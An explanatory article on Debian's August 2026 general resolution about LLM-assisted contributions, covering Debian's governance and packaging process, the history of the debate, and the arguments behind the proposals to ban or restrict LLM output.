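# Debian's 2026 vote on LLM-assisted contributions

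## What Debian is and how it makes rules

Debian is a volunteer project that produces a free operating system. In August 2026 its members voted on whether people may use large language models (LLMs) when contributing to it. LLMs are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that generate text or code in response to a prompt. The winning text neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI, the ballot's wider term for LLMs and similar tools. Contributors are responsible for whatever they submit and are encouraged, but not required, to disclose AI assistance.

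The official record of the vote, Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), labels the eight proposals A to H, and the ballot numbered them 1 to 8 in the same order. Choice 5, "Responsible Use of Generative AI", won. A ninth option, "None of the above", let voters reject proposals they found unacceptable. Debian had 1,045 voting members at the time.

### From upstream software to a Debian package

Debian is a Linux distribution. The programs that make up a Linux system come from thousands of separate projects, each with its own habits and release dates. *Ubuntu and Debian* (2010), a talk by Lucas Nussbaum, who later proposed choice 2, explains that a distribution takes their software, fits it together to a common standard, checks its quality and supports its users. Debian's developers call the outside projects "upstream" because code flows down from them into the distribution. Debian 13, the stable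 version released in August 2025, consists of 69,830 packages and about 1.46 billion lines of code, including the Linux kernel, the Python language and the LibreOffice office suite (Debian, 2025).

A package is software in a form that the system can install, upgrade and remove automatically. Under Debian's *Managing Packages*, anyone who wants to add one first checks a public list to see whether somebody else is already working on it, then files a report that announces the plan, describes the program and gives its licence. Next they write the packaging, which includes a build script, a changelog and a copyright file. The Debian Wiki describes a layout for newcomers in which the upstream source is in one archive and Debian's additions and changes are in a separate patch. The packager builds and tests the result against "unstable", the branch where active development takes place. Packages on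 their way to a stable release wait in another branch, "testing".

Not everyone who writes a package can put it into Debian's archive. The Debian Wiki sets out who may upload and who may vote:

| Role | Upload to the archive | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Debian Contributor (anyone who contributes) | Through a sponsor | No |
| Debian Maintainer | Certain packages only | No |
| Debian Developer, uploading | All packages | Yes |
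| Debian Developer, non-uploading | Through a sponsor | Yes |

The second title, Debian Maintainer, is easily confused with the lowercase "maintainer", which means whoever looks after a given package. That person may hold any of the four roles. A Debian Maintainer has a formal status, and the archive accepts their signed uploads only for packages to which they hold rights.

A sponsor is a Debian Developer who uploads a package for someone who cannot. The sponsor first checks the quality of the packaging, looks for serious bugs and judges whether the package could harm Debian's build machines or its users' systems. The check can take days or weeks, and the sponsor is responsible for what goes into the archive. Sponsors are scarce, which the Debian Wiki attributes partly to Debian having more contributors than members and partly to this responsibility, since a sponsor who misses malicious code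 is at fault. In January 2025 a Debian Maintainer wrote to a Debian mailing list, in *Can Debian Maintainers sponsor packages?* (2025), that the team packaging ROCm, a set of programs for computing on graphics processors, had too few Debian Developers to review its work. A colleague had suggested that the maintainer sponsor packages, but the rules allow only Debian Developers to do so.

Sponsorship is also how people join. Debian expects applicants to have submitted patches and worked with a sponsor for a while. *Applying to Become a Member* also requires a cryptographic key that an existing member has signed, usually after meeting in person, and an "advocate", a Debian Developer who has worked with the applicant and vouches for them. Review therefore keeps bad packages out and is also the main way for existing members to get to know the people who may one day replace them.

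### Upstream code and direct contributions

Most of the proposals on the 2026 ballot covered only direct contributions, meaning work done for Debian itself, and not upstream code, which outside projects write. For example, the OpenSSH project writes OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, and Debian 13 includes version 10.0p1. Debian's maintainers write the build script, changelog and copyright file that turn the program into a package. Choice 1, which sought to ban LLM-assisted contributions, would have forbidden a maintainer from using an LLM to write the build script, but Debian could still have shipped OpenSSH if one of its developers had used an LLM to write part of the program.

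Direct contributions include much more than packaging. Choice 1 also counted Debian's own software, its websites, and documentation and translations by Debian contributors. Some patches count as direct contributions and others don't. Choice 1 left out security fixes from upstream, so a maintainer could have copied one from OpenSSH without asking how its author wrote it. Under choice 7, a patch sent to Debian's bug tracker was a direct contribution.

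Packages that Debian accepts also reach users of other Linux distributions. Ubuntu, which is also widely used, derives its packages from Debian's, and *Upstream and downstream*, by Ubuntu's developers, describes Debian as Ubuntu's upstream. For part of each release cycle, Ubuntu automatically copies new and updated packages from Debian unstable, except those it has modified, according to its *Importing changes from Debian (merges & syncs)*. A build script that a Debian contributor generated with an LLM can therefore reach Ubuntu's users without anyone at Ubuntu deciding to accept it. Linux Mint and elementary OS also belong to the Debian family, as It's FOSS noted in *Debian 13 "Trixie" Released*.

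### What LLMs do for a packager

The lightest use is completion, where the packager types part of a line and the tool suggests the rest. Choice 4 gave the example of tab completion in Copilot, a coding assistant, and acknowledged that people may use it without realising that it relies on a generative model. A packager can also ask the tool to explain a pasted build error, draft a changelog, translate text or review a patch.

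A coding agent is an LLM with access to files and a command line. In late 2026 a packager can give an agent a new upstream release and ask for a finished package. The agent writes the packaging files, runs the build, and uses the error messages to correct the files until the build succeeds. It can also run lintian, Debian's program for finding common packaging mistakes. Neither check catches every mistake. A package with a false statement in its copyright file can still build, so somebody has to compare that file with the source.

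### The standing rules

Debian already had several sets of rules that bear on LLM output, although none of them was written with LLMs in mind.

The oldest is the Social Contract, the project's promise to its users and the free software community. Bruce Perens drafted it, other developers refined it by email over a month in June 1997, and the project ratified it that July. In the current version, ratified in October 2022, the project promises to keep its system entirely free, give its improvements back to the free software community, keep its bug reports public, and put the interests of its users and of free software first (Debian, 2022). A fifth clause provides separate areas of the archive for works that do not meet Debian's standard of freedom. Every new member pledges to uphold the contract.

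That standard is the Debian Free Software Guidelines (DFSG), a list of ten conditions in the same document. A licence must let anyone redistribute the software, sell it as part of a larger collection, modify it and pass on the modified version under the same terms. It may not exclude any group of people or any field of work, such as business or genetic research. The program must come with its source code. Perens later removed the references to Debian from the list to create the Open Source Definition. The conditions cover what recipients may do with a program and what they must receive, but not which tools its author used. LLM output raises a question under the DFSG only if someone other than the contributor may hold rights in it, or if the tool's terms restrict how the output may be used.

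The Debian Policy Manual sets the requirements for packages. It requires everything in "main", the part of the archive that makes up the distribution proper, to comply with the DFSG. Each package must include a copyright file with a copy of its licence and, usually, its copyright notices. Under the manual, if a program has a copyright notice but no statement of what is permitted, nothing is permitted. The FTP team, which oversees the archive, has the final say on whether a copyright file is good enough. The manual also reserves the right to exclude files if distributing them would break a law, or if distributing or using them raises "an ethical conflict". Debian's written rules therefore gave some basis for ethical as well as legal objections before anyone proposed a policy on LLMs.

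The Code of Conduct governs how people treat one another on Debian's mailing lists and other channels. Under the version Debian (2014) adopted, people should be respectful, assume good faith, collaborate, write concisely and prefer public discussion to private. Serious or persistent offenders face temporary or permanent bans from those channels. Debian's later guide to interpreting the code extends it to all activity within the project and lists loss of status among the possible penalties.

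### How a general resolution works

None of these documents settled whether a contributor may use an LLM. Under the constitution, last revised in March 2022 (Debian, 2022), individual developers may make any decision about their own work. To set a common rule for the project, developers can vote on a general resolution. They have used these votes to decide which program should start the system, how to treat non-free firmware and what to say about the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act.

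The procedure runs as follows:

1. **Proposal.** A Debian Developer publishes a draft on a public mailing list, and at least five others second it. The Project Leader, whom the developers elect each year, and the Technical Committee, which settles technical disputes, can propose a text without seconds.
2. **Discussion.** This lasts between two and three weeks, though the Project Leader can move either limit by up to a week. In 2026 it ran from 23 July to 13 August.
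3. **Rival options.** During the discussion any developer can put forward a competing text, again with five seconds. The proposer of a text can amend it if none of its seconds objects within 24 hours. A new or amended option can prolong the discussion, so that people have time to read it.
4. **Ballot.** The Project Secretary, who runs the vote, puts all the surviving texts on a single ballot together with None of the above. Developers normally have two weeks to vote by email. In 2026 they voted from 15 to 28 August.
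5. **Count.** Voters rank the options, and they may rank some equally or leave some out. The Secretary drops any option that fails to attract a minimum number of votes or to reach its required majority against None of the above, and then compares the remaining options in pairs.

Individual votes are secret, but the Secretary publishes the anonymous ballots afterwards so that anyone can repeat the count.

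This procedure makes it easy to offer a compromise. A developer who dislikes a proposal can write a different one and find five colleagues who want to see it on the ballot, instead of campaigning to defeat the first. Developers can also support more than one proposal. Nussbaum, for example, proposed choice 2 and seconded choices 5 and 6.

### Two majorities, and what each can do

The constitution requires a three-to-one majority to change either of Debian's two "Foundation Documents", the Social Contract and the DFSG. For every voter who ranks such a proposal below "None of the above", at least three must rank it above. Choice 1 was the only proposal on the 2026 ballot that needed this majority, because it would have added its ban to the Social Contract as a sixth clause. If it had passed, repealing the ban would have required another three-to-one vote, and in the meantime every new member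 would have pledged to uphold it.

The other seven proposals needed only a simple majority, meaning that more voters had to rank each one above "None of the above" than below it. Several invoked section 4.1(5) of the constitution, which lets developers issue nontechnical policies and statements, including position statements on "issues of the day".

A resolution that needs only a simple majority can still set binding rules. Debian's *General Resolution* (2014) adopted the Code of Conduct, which allows people to be banned, by simple majority. Choice 3 would have added rules on LLMs to that code, with disciplinary action for people who broke them. Choice 7, which also needed only a simple majority, would have disallowed AI output as a direct contribution. The constitution doesn't require anyone to do work for Debian, but it forbids members from actively working against decisions the project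 has properly made, whatever majority was needed. How far a resolution binds people therefore depends mostly on whether its wording requires something of them, requests it, or only describes the project's view.

The required majority matters more for how long a decision lasts. A simple majority can replace a position statement with a later one. Under choices 2 and 5, the project's position could also change over time without another general resolution, though developers could still use one if they needed a decision and could not reach consensus.

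## How the question reached a vote, 2024 to August 2026

Debian's developers discussed generative AI three times before Matthias Geiger proposed a ban in July 2026. In 2024 they talked about a policy on contributions but did not agree on one. In 2025 Mo Zhou proposed a resolution on the related question of whether AI models can count as free software, then withdrew it. In February 2026 Nussbaum drafted a text that would have allowed AI-assisted contributions, but he did not force a vote.

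### A request for a policy, May 2024

Tiago Bortoletto Vaz started the 2024 discussion on the debian-project mailing list. Gentoo, another Linux distribution, had banned AI-generated contributions, and Vaz thought Debian might need a rule too. He feared that LLM output was already harming the project and mentioned suspected LLM output from membership applicants. He offered Gentoo's policy as a possible model and suggested a general resolution.

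An LLM-written digest, *Detailed Summary of the Debian AI-Generated Content Discussion (May 2024)*, outlines the replies. Nussbaum (2026) linked to it when Vaz reminded developers of the old thread, but warned that he had not checked it, so it may misreport who argued what.

According to the digest, Ansgar Burchardt regarded AI as another tool, like non-free products such as Photoshop and Gmail, and Sam Hartman trusted developers to use it appropriately. Dominik George answered that the problem was the output, because nobody could write an accurate copyright file for it. Russ Allbery preferred to wait, and to treat any DFSG violation caused by AI content in a package as an ordinary bug. Stefano Zacchiroli suggested a rule from scientific journals, under which authors may use AI to improve a text but not to create it, and must disclose its use. Zhou wanted anyone who used AI to take responsibility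 for its mistakes.

Vaz concluded that the project was far from consensus and that teams should apply their own criteria for the time being. Several of these ideas came back in 2026. The winning text is close to Zhou's rule, and choice 7 uses George's distinction between using a tool and submitting its output. Vaz seconded choices 3, 4 and 7, but not the outright ban.

### AI models as free software, 2025

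A trained model is essentially a large file of numbers. Its makers may release that file under a free licence but withhold the training data or the training program. Zhou proposed that models released this way do not meet the DFSG, which would have kept them out of main. He left open whether Debian could put them in non-free, a separate area of the archive. Debian's record dates the start of the discussion to 21 April 2025 and lists eight seconders.

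Supporters of the proposal based their argument on the purpose of source code. Someone who has only a model's weights can't find out how its makers built it or labelled their data. Training data can be too large for Debian to store, but supporters of a strict reading considered this a practical problem, not a reason to do without source.

Thorsten Glaser wanted stricter conditions. His *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025) would have accepted only models whose makers had obtained the training works legally and honoured all their licences. A later version also covered works made with the help of a model. Such a work could be at most as free as the model, so code written with the help of a non-free model could not enter main. That clause shifted the debate from which models Debian could distribute to how people write software.

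Glaser (2026) resubmitted the text on 26 February 2026 in answer to Nussbaum's draft. Burchardt (2026) objected that the clause would ban the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter, LLVM (a widely used set of tools for building compilers) and the software that depends on them. Geiger's proposal in July avoided this problem by not covering upstream code, and Glaser seconded it.

The Project Secretary, Kurt Roeckx, announced the 2025 resolution on 2 May, and Puydt (2025) replied within half an hour that the link to the text led to a broken page. Spam filters also caused problems. Zhou withdrew the proposal before it reached a vote.

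Five of the eight developers who seconded Zhou's proposal also seconded proposals in 2026, but not all the same ones. Timo Röhling, Matthias Urlichs and Christian Kastner seconded choice 5, Gunnar Wolf seconded choices 4 and 6, and Andrea Pappacoda seconded choice 3, which asked contributors to avoid LLMs. Seconding a proposal shows only that a developer wants it on the ballot. Even so, some developers who wanted a strict rule for models were evidently open to a permissive one for contributors.

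### Nussbaum's draft, February 2026

On 18 February 2026 Nussbaum posted a draft resolution to debian-vote, the mailing list where developers discuss general resolutions. He wrote that "recent discussions" had made a resolution necessary. Developers had been arguing under the subject line "DFSG-new-queue is AI-generated", and Glaser's message of 26 February still had both that subject and the new one.

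Nussbaum, in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions*, proposed to allow contributions that an LLM had generated in part or in full, on seven conditions:

1. **Legal compatibility:** the AI tool's terms should not restrict how Debian and its users can use, modify or distribute the output.
2. **Licensing and attribution:** if the output includes other people's copyrighted material, the contributor should check that its licence is compatible and give credit.
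3. **Accountability:** contributors take full responsibility for what they submit, and should understand it and be able to justify it.
4. **Disclosure:** contributors should disclose the tool when they take a significant portion of a contribution from it without modifying it by hand.
5. **Bulk changes:** contributors should discuss mass or automated submissions beforehand, and a human should oversee them.
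6. **Courtesy:** contributors should label AI-generated text in mailing-list and bug discussions, for the sake of members who wish to avoid it.
7. **Confidentiality:** contributors must not use generative AI tools with private or sensitive project information.

Only the condition on confidentiality contained the word "must". Nussbaum took parts of the draft from the policies of the Linux Foundation, the Fedora distribution and Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. He disclosed that he had used AI tools to improve the draft and that the seventh condition came from one of them.

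Harlan Lieberman-Berg urged Nussbaum to hold off on a resolution, arguing that free software developers were still debating the subject and that a premature vote could split the project. Nussbaum replied that Apache, Eclipse, Mozilla's Firefox and other projects already had policies or guidelines. He also thought the existing situation was bad for people who used AI. Many members had found AI tools useful for Debian work, he wrote, but they mostly kept quiet about it in public because a group of people attacked anyone who admitted using them. He wanted these members to be able to share their experience, and people who disliked AI to be able to limit their exposure to it.

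Nussbaum did not say how many of these silent users there were, and his evidence for them was what people had told him in private. He did not expect to change anyone's mind about AI in general, and compared the subject to politics or to the old quarrel between users of the text editors Vi and Emacs. He hoped developers could agree to disagree and settle how to work together. Bécue (2026), who later wrote choice 4, was unsettled by the speed of the process. He objected that starting with a draft resolution left too little time to hear from contributors who were not members and so had no vote. Vernon (2026) complained that the draft played down the ethics of using generative AI.

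### "AI" or "LLM"

Allbery asked people drafting proposals to describe precisely which technologies they meant. Nussbaum thought the specific technology didn't matter much, because the draft was about automated tools for analysing and generating code. To test this, he wrote a version that named no particular technology, and he believed it worked just as well.

He compared the problem with an old dispute over BitKeeper, a proprietary program that Linux kernel developers had used to manage their code. He asked whether taking a hard line against tools would also require Debian to stop automated testing because of the computing resources it needs, or to forbid contributors from using non-free text editors or even spellcheckers.

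Sean Whitton (2026) did not accept this argument. He agreed that it was time to look for a way to disagree peacefully, but pointed out that LLM sceptics were concerned with how LLMs in particular are produced. A spellchecker does not raise the same concern, so a text about tools in general would leave out the reason for the dispute. Nussbaum's reply partly supported this view, because the drawbacks he listed included the technology's control by private companies, its environmental cost and the lack of a fully free alternative, all of which depend on who builds the tools and how.

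Whitton also wanted the draft to say "LLM" rather than "AI" and to distinguish between searching code, reviewing it, making prototypes, restructuring existing code and generating code for production. Other developers could then propose allowing only some of these uses. Nussbaum saw little use in such distinctions as long as the tools generated content that went into Debian. He preferred "AI" because it covered the model, the company that runs it and the agent on the contributor's computer.

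Whitton answered that a developer might use an LLM as an elaborate find-and-replace to restructure code, and that some voters might accept this while rejecting newly generated code. He conceded that nobody could detect the difference afterwards, but he thought developers should be able to vote on what they believed was acceptable, whether or not Debian could check it. He suggested "LLMs and surrounding tooling" as the name.

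The developers never settled on one term. The resolution's official title in July was "LLM usage in Debian", but the titles of choices 2 and 4 refer to "AI" and the titles of choices 5 and 6 to "generative AI". Whitton's wish to separate uses had more effect, since choice 7 allows contributors to use generative AI for research, analysis and criticism but not to submit its output. Whitton and Allbery both seconded it.

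### Why Nussbaum did not force a vote

The Debian (2026) list archive has 67 messages for that February, all in the discussion of Nussbaum's draft. Four of the people who later wrote ballot options took part: Nussbaum, Bécue, Marc Haber and Holger Levsen.

Nussbaum had written the draft in response to attacks on people who used AI in Debian. On 3 March he explained that he had concentrated on direct contributions "because that's what was attacked". The discussion of the draft was civil, and he was content to let it continue on the mailing list instead of forcing a vote.

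Simon Richter (2026) agreed that direct contributions were the right place to start, since Debian has little influence over upstream projects, but he was less happy to leave matters to individual judgement. He argued that even if some developers could use AI responsibly, Debian could not assume this of everyone who wanted to contribute, so it would have to vet people more strictly before letting them upload, or have other developers approve each contribution. He wanted rules in advance because Debian had only a few, heavy-handed ways to respond to a bad upload. In July he seconded the proposal to ban LLM-assisted contributions.

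### From one proposal to eight

Geiger, with Jesse Rhodes, submitted that proposal on 22 July 2026, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Developers Debate Ban on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). Geiger wrote about problems that had built up over time, including automated scraping for training data that had made parts of Debian's infrastructure unreachable. Neither the proposal nor Linuxiac's report mentions a specific incident that prompted it. Geiger drew some of his ideas and wording from Gentoo's ban, the policy of the code-hosting site Codeberg, and a GNOME discussion about Loupe, an image viewer whose developers had stopped accepting AI-generated contributions.

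Unlike Nussbaum's draft in February, Geiger's text was a formal proposal, and eight developers seconded it. Debian would have to vote unless he withdrew it, so developers who had been content to have no rule now faced a ballot that included a ban.

Nussbaum submitted a revised version of his February draft two days after Geiger. By the time of the vote it had six conditions instead of seven, because he had merged the labelling of messages into the condition on disclosure. He had also widened that condition to cover work "substantially assisted" by a tool as well as unmodified output. The new version was looser in other respects. Contributors no longer had to credit the owners of copyrighted material in the output, though they still had to check that they had the right to submit it. They could also use AI with confidential information as long as the tool did not send it to an untrusted provider,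 which allowed the use of models that run on a contributor's own computer.

Two more proposals followed within days. A Hacker News discussion, *LLM Usage in Debian*, had "Three Proposals" in its title, and within hours a reader pointed out that there were now four. Open Source For You's *Debian Eyes Project-Wide Rules For LLM Contributions* (2026) also counted four on 27 July. The other four arrived before the ballot opened. The table gives the titles on the ballot and the number of seconds that Debian recorded for each:

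| Choice | Title | Proposer | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ban LLM contributions from Debian via Social Contract | Matthias Geiger | 8 |
| 2 | Allow AI-Assisted Contributions with conditions | Lucas Nussbaum | 9 |
| 3 | Reject LLMs as far as practical, update Code of Conduct | Ian Jackson | 9 |
| 4 | Accept AI contributions for Debian specific work | Pierre-Elliott Bécue | 7 |
| 5 | Responsible Use of Generative AI | Marc Haber | 11 |
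| 6 | A cautious approach to generative AI | Tobias Frost | 6 |
| 7 | Debian is created by humans | Gard Spreemann | 9 |
| 8 | Avoid the use of LLM: climate destruction is a deal breaker | Holger Levsen | 17 |

The proposers borrowed wording from one another. Haber's choice 5 opens with the same paragraph as Nussbaum's February draft, and its rule that a human must oversee automated changes repeats a sentence from that draft word for word. Some of the text that Debian adopted in August therefore dated from February. Levsen took several passages of choice 8 almost unchanged from Frost's choice 6, replacing "generative AI" with "LLM". Spreemann acknowledged that the wording of choice 1 had influenced choice 7.

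They also seconded rival texts. Bécue seconded the ban in choice 1, although his own choice 4 called banning AI "counter-productive and unenforceable". Geiger seconded choices 3 and 8, and Frost seconded choice 5. The final ballot had several options that differed only in detail.

According to Debian's record, the discussion began on 23 July, a day earlier than the press reported. An extension added a week to the usual minimum period. In that period, Nussbaum amended his text twice and Jackson amended his once, while Bécue and Levsen made smaller changes.

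### The ballot

On 15 August, the first day of voting, the Secretary issued a corrected ballot. Its numbering and titles appear in the table above. The title of choice 1 still differs slightly on Debian's vote page, where it begins "No LLM contributions to Debian" instead of "Ban LLM contributions from Debian".

Voters had eight texts to compare, some of them long. *Debian General Resolution 2026/002* (2026), a web page on a Debian server, showed them side by side and could sort them from most restrictive to most permissive. Its makers used an LLM to produce the comparison and warned that it might contain errors. It contained at least one. The text version, *Debian General Resolution* (2026), lists choices 2, 5, 6 and 8 as statements that could change without another resolution, but only choices 2 and 5 have a clause allowing this.

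One voter wrote in *Programming and GR 2026 002* (2026) that he found some truth and some falsehood in all eight texts and did not understand why choices 2 and 4 were separate proposals. He had largely stayed out of the earlier debates, partly because he found them disheartening and too focused on whether LLMs were good or bad. He thought the current state of LLMs was disastrous but did not have to stay that way, and he felt closest to choice 8.

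Others campaigned in public. A week into the voting, Mahinovs (2026) reviewed each proposal in *Optimistic take on AI* and called choice 1 the worst and most inconsistent. He argued that if the copyright status of AI output really was unclear, Debian should also reject upstream software that contained it.

Two days before the vote closed, Raphaël Hertzog wrote in *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM* (2026) that he would make AI disappear if he could, but that he also wanted a result that would not divide Debian or put off newcomers. He had friends on every side and had twice hesitated to publish his views for fear of damaging those friendships. He was glad the ballot was secret, so people could vote as they believed without being afraid.

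## Proposals to keep LLM output out of Debian

Three of the eight proposals would have barred LLM-written material from at least some contributions to Debian. Choice 1 would have banned all LLM-assisted contributions. Choice 7 would have kept LLM output out of Debian but let people use LLMs in other ways. Choice 3 would have required people to write their own messages and disclose any use of LLMs, but only asked them to avoid LLMs in the rest of their work. One developer, Antoine Le Gonidec, seconded all three.

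### Choice 1: a ban in the Social Contract

Choice 1 (proposal A on Debian's vote page) would have added a sixth point to the Social Contract, refusing direct contributions "written with the use or assistance of" LLMs or other generative AI. Geiger's list of what it covered included packaging, Debian's own software, websites, documentation, translations and official project communication. He exempted upstream code and AI-related software, so Debian could have kept distributing programs that run LLMs, but nobody could have used an LLM to package them. Under the new point, upstream software made with an LLM's help, among other things, "may be included at a later date", by which Geiger presumably meant that the ban might one day extend to it.

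He gave four reasons. On copyright, he argued that the legal status of LLM output is unclear, and that Debian already refuses human work when its legal status is unclear. On quality, he argued that LLMs mix packaging conventions from different periods of Debian's history, and that newcomers cannot recognise or fix the result. On community, he argued that reviewing LLM output exhausts reviewers, while its submitters don't learn enough to replace them. On ethics, he argued that LLM companies disregard licences and overload public websites, including Debian's, to collect training data, and that LLMs are available only because of this.

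The arguments about quality and community are stronger when combined. Geiger conceded that an experienced packager might find an LLM somewhat useful, and that its errors might not matter if Debian were a closed group of experts who never left. But members do leave, and their replacements learn by packaging software and having others correct their work. If Geiger is right, Debian cannot judge LLMs by what its best packagers do with them, because it also has to train new packagers.

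Geiger also maintained that LLM contributions already went against documents Debian had ratified, and that the new point would only "remove all doubt". He argued that Debian's policy and the DFSG require clear licensing, which LLM output lacks, and that the Social Contract puts users first, who choose Debian because it is reliable. The licensing argument depends on the copyright argument. The reliability argument is weaker, because a duty to users is a reason to reject an unreliable package, whoever or whatever wrote it, but not obviously a reason to reject a sound one. If the existing documents did imply a ban, developers could have said so in a position statement, which needs only a simple majority. Geiger instead chose the route that needed a three-to-one majority.

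### Choice 3: requests about code, rules about messages

Ian Jackson had condemned generative AI in much stronger terms six months earlier, when a January 2026 mailing-list discussion about the files that accompany package uploads turned into an argument about AI. Jackson (2026), in *"AI" is fractally terrible and should be beyond our pale*, called the technology an environmental disaster, a theft from creators and a scheme for impoverishing workers. Nussbaum had suggested that anyone who wanted to ban AI-assisted contributions should propose an official policy. Jackson was indignant that Debian should need one when AI companies' scrapers were taking down Salsa, which hosts Debian developers' code. He wrote that even people who did not care about the other harms should care about Debian itself.

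The text he proposed in July, choice 3 (proposal C), is milder. It states that LLM output would ideally form no part of any software that people rely on, but that a complete ban in Debian is "currently impractical" because many upstream projects take a different view. This is a good reason for Debian not to reject every program that contains LLM output, but it does not explain why Debian could not ban LLMs from its own packaging, as choice 1 would have done while exempting upstream code. Jackson's text gives no other reason for not doing so. He evidently found such a ban acceptable, since he seconded choice 1.

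Choice 3 begins with three requests: that contributors avoid LLMs in their Debian work, that decision-makers in Debian discourage them as far as practical, and that everyone else, inside or outside Debian, refrain from using them too. Five numbered points follow, which would have supplemented the Code of Conduct:

- People must write messages to other people without LLM assistance. This covers bug reports, mailing-list posts, discussions on Salsa and posts on Planet Debian, a site that collects contributors' blogs.
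- Moderators and disciplinary teams may make narrow exceptions to the rule on messages and decide how to interpret it.
- Contributors must disclose any use of an LLM for Debian work, however small.
- Individual projects and maintainers may ban LLM contributions completely, and everyone must respect those bans, including bans by upstream projects.
- Breaking these rules counts as breaking the relevant code of conduct and should lead to "swift and proportionate disciplinary action".

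*Programming and GR 2026 002*, by the voter Wouter Verhelst, describes choice 3 as weaker than choice 1 in some places and stronger in others. For example, under choice 3 a packager could have uploaded a build script that an LLM wrote, as long as they said so and the package's maintainers had not banned it, but could not have asked the LLM to tidy up an email about the script.

That looks backwards if the main danger is defective software, but it makes more sense if the danger is to the way people work together. The first harm on Jackson's list is that LLMs undermine how free software communities form. Rust's developers had a similar complaint. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) describes contributors who pasted a reviewer's comments into an LLM and pasted its answer back. Reviewers had wanted to know what the contributor thought, and could have consulted an LLM themselves.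 The pasted replies also made them wonder whether they were dealing with a person at all. Reviewers can test a build script without knowing its author, but a reply to a question about the script is useful mainly as evidence of what its author understands.

Hertzog grouped choice 3 with choices 1 and 7 as texts that forbid LLM use, and ranked all three below "None of the above". He feared that refusing LLMs would discourage newcomers and drive out some members, though he expected others to leave if Debian accepted LLMs. But he also wanted each maintainer or team to be free to refuse LLM-assisted work in their own part of Debian. Choice 3 would have guaranteed that freedom while letting other maintainers accept such work.

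### Choice 7: using the tool without submitting its output

In proposing choice 7 (proposal G), Gard Spreemann wrote that Debian has strict rules about what goes into the distribution but does not usually tell people which tools to use. His proposal would therefore have disallowed "the output of generative AI as direct contributions to Debian". Contributors could still have used generative AI to explore, research, analyse or criticise, provided the work they submitted complied with the DFSG and the Social Contract. His list of direct contributions was longer than Geiger's and included messages, bug reports and patches sent to Debian's bug tracker, Salsa or the mailing lists.

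Spreemann named two models for his proposal, which was stricter than both. The first is the *AI Policy* of the GNU Compiler Collection (GCC), a widely used set of compilers. For now, GCC's developers decline "legally significant" contributions that include or derive from LLM-generated content. But maintainers may accept contributions too small to be legally significant, and test cases of any size, if the contributor labels them.

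The second model is the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, which covers the repository that holds Rust's compiler and standard library. It allows people to use LLMs to answer questions, analyse, check and suggest, but "not to create". As an experiment, however, it permits LLM-created code if a reviewer agrees beforehand to look at the change, the contributor tests it thoroughly, and both commit to understanding it fully. For contributors from outside the project, the change must also be very unlikely to undermine the language's safety guarantees. Spreemann's text made no exception for small changes, tests or willing reviewers.

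Choice 7 also did not say how much a person must rewrite before LLM output becomes their own work. Verhelst took it to mean that someone could have an LLM do a job and then independently write the same thing again. The Rust Project considers generated text "originally created by an LLM" however much someone edits it, but allows people to study several generated solutions and then write their own from scratch. If Debian had adopted choice 7, its developers would have had to work out a similar rule afterwards, probably during a dispute about a particular patch.

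### Who does the checking

Spreemann's central argument was that generative AI benefits its users but raises practical, legal, ethical and ecological concerns that call for extra care or work, and that this work "often ends up being borne by people other than those wielding the AI". He attributed much of Debian's stability to contributors' respect for one another's work and time, and he thought this imbalance would erode that respect.

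Writing a patch by hand takes time, which limits how many patches a contributor can send and gives the reviewer some reason to think the contributor understands the patch. If an LLM writes it, the contributor may spend only a few minutes on it, but the reviewer still has to read, test and judge the whole thing. Reviewers will probably also receive more patches, because they take less time to produce.

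Nelson reported this from experience at Rust. A polished pull request (a proposed change) used to indicate that somebody had worked hard, understood the code and might want to join, so reviewers were reluctant to close one and willing to coach its author. LLMs made all three inferences unreliable. Nelson also pointed out that, besides catching bugs, reviewers spend much of their effort deciding whether a change is a good idea, which they cannot determine from the code alone. When Nelson wrote, 1,281 pull requests were open. This backlog reflects a shortage of reviewers, but it doesn't measure how much work LLMs have added, because Rust already had more people who wanted to write code than people willing to review it, and Nelson did not say how many of the open requests involved an LLM.

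The winning text holds contributors responsible for what they submit, but this only partly answers Spreemann. A reviewer usually discovers that a contributor has not checked their own work only after spending the time to review it. Simon Richter added in March that whoever supervises an LLM must be able to do the task unaided and also repeatedly evaluate the LLM's solutions. If other developers supply that supervision, he argued, their extra work cancels out the gain in efficiency, at least until people start approving one another's contributions.

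The argument applies best to a newcomer whose package needs the attention of one of Debian's few sponsors. It is weaker for a Debian Developer who uploads their own packages without review, though Choice 7 would have treated both alike. If that developer has an LLM write a patch and checks it carefully, they have done most of the extra work themselves. Other people bear the consequences if the check was careless, if someone later inherits code that nobody understands, or if the project faces a copyright claim. The first two can happen with handwritten code too.

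Some uses that Spreemann allowed can also create work for others. Someone could use an LLM to find fifty suspected bugs, write each report by hand and leave the maintainers to find out which are real. Choice 7 had no rule against this beyond its general reminder about the DFSG and the Social Contract. The Rust Project allows people to look for bugs with an LLM only if they personally verify what they find.

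Other projects try to shift the burden back to the contributor without a ban. At Rust, nobody has to review LLM-created code unless they volunteer, and if such code makes up more than half of the changes merged in six weeks, the project stops merging it for at least ten days. The *LLM tool policy* of GDAL, a geographic data software project, gives maintainers a standard reply to submissions that break its rules. Maintainers can use it to ask the contributor to justify why the work is valuable enough to review.

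These policies let reviewers turn down work that isn't worth their time, which addresses the most direct form of the imbalance. Spreemann's case for barring LLM output even when a reviewer is happy to look at it also depends on the output substantially burdening others, such as later maintainers and users. He wrote that responsibility for the output passes to the wider project, but gave no examples. His argument makes a good case for letting maintainers refuse LLM output, as choice 3 would have done, and a weaker one for stopping them from accepting it.

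### Four cases under the three texts

The proposals differ more in practice than their titles suggest. The table shows how each would treat four ordinary uses of an LLM. Choice 3 discourages even the uses it allows.

| Case | Choice 1 | Choice 3 | Choice 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An LLM writes a patch for a Debian package | Forbidden | Allowed if disclosed, unless the maintainer bans it | Forbidden |
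| An LLM polishes the wording of a bug report | Unclear | Forbidden, unless moderators make an exception | Forbidden |
| An LLM translates Debian's documentation | Forbidden | Probably allowed if disclosed, unless the maintainer bans it | Forbidden |
| An LLM finds a bug and a person writes the fix | Unclear | Allowed if disclosed, unless the maintainer bans it | Allowed |

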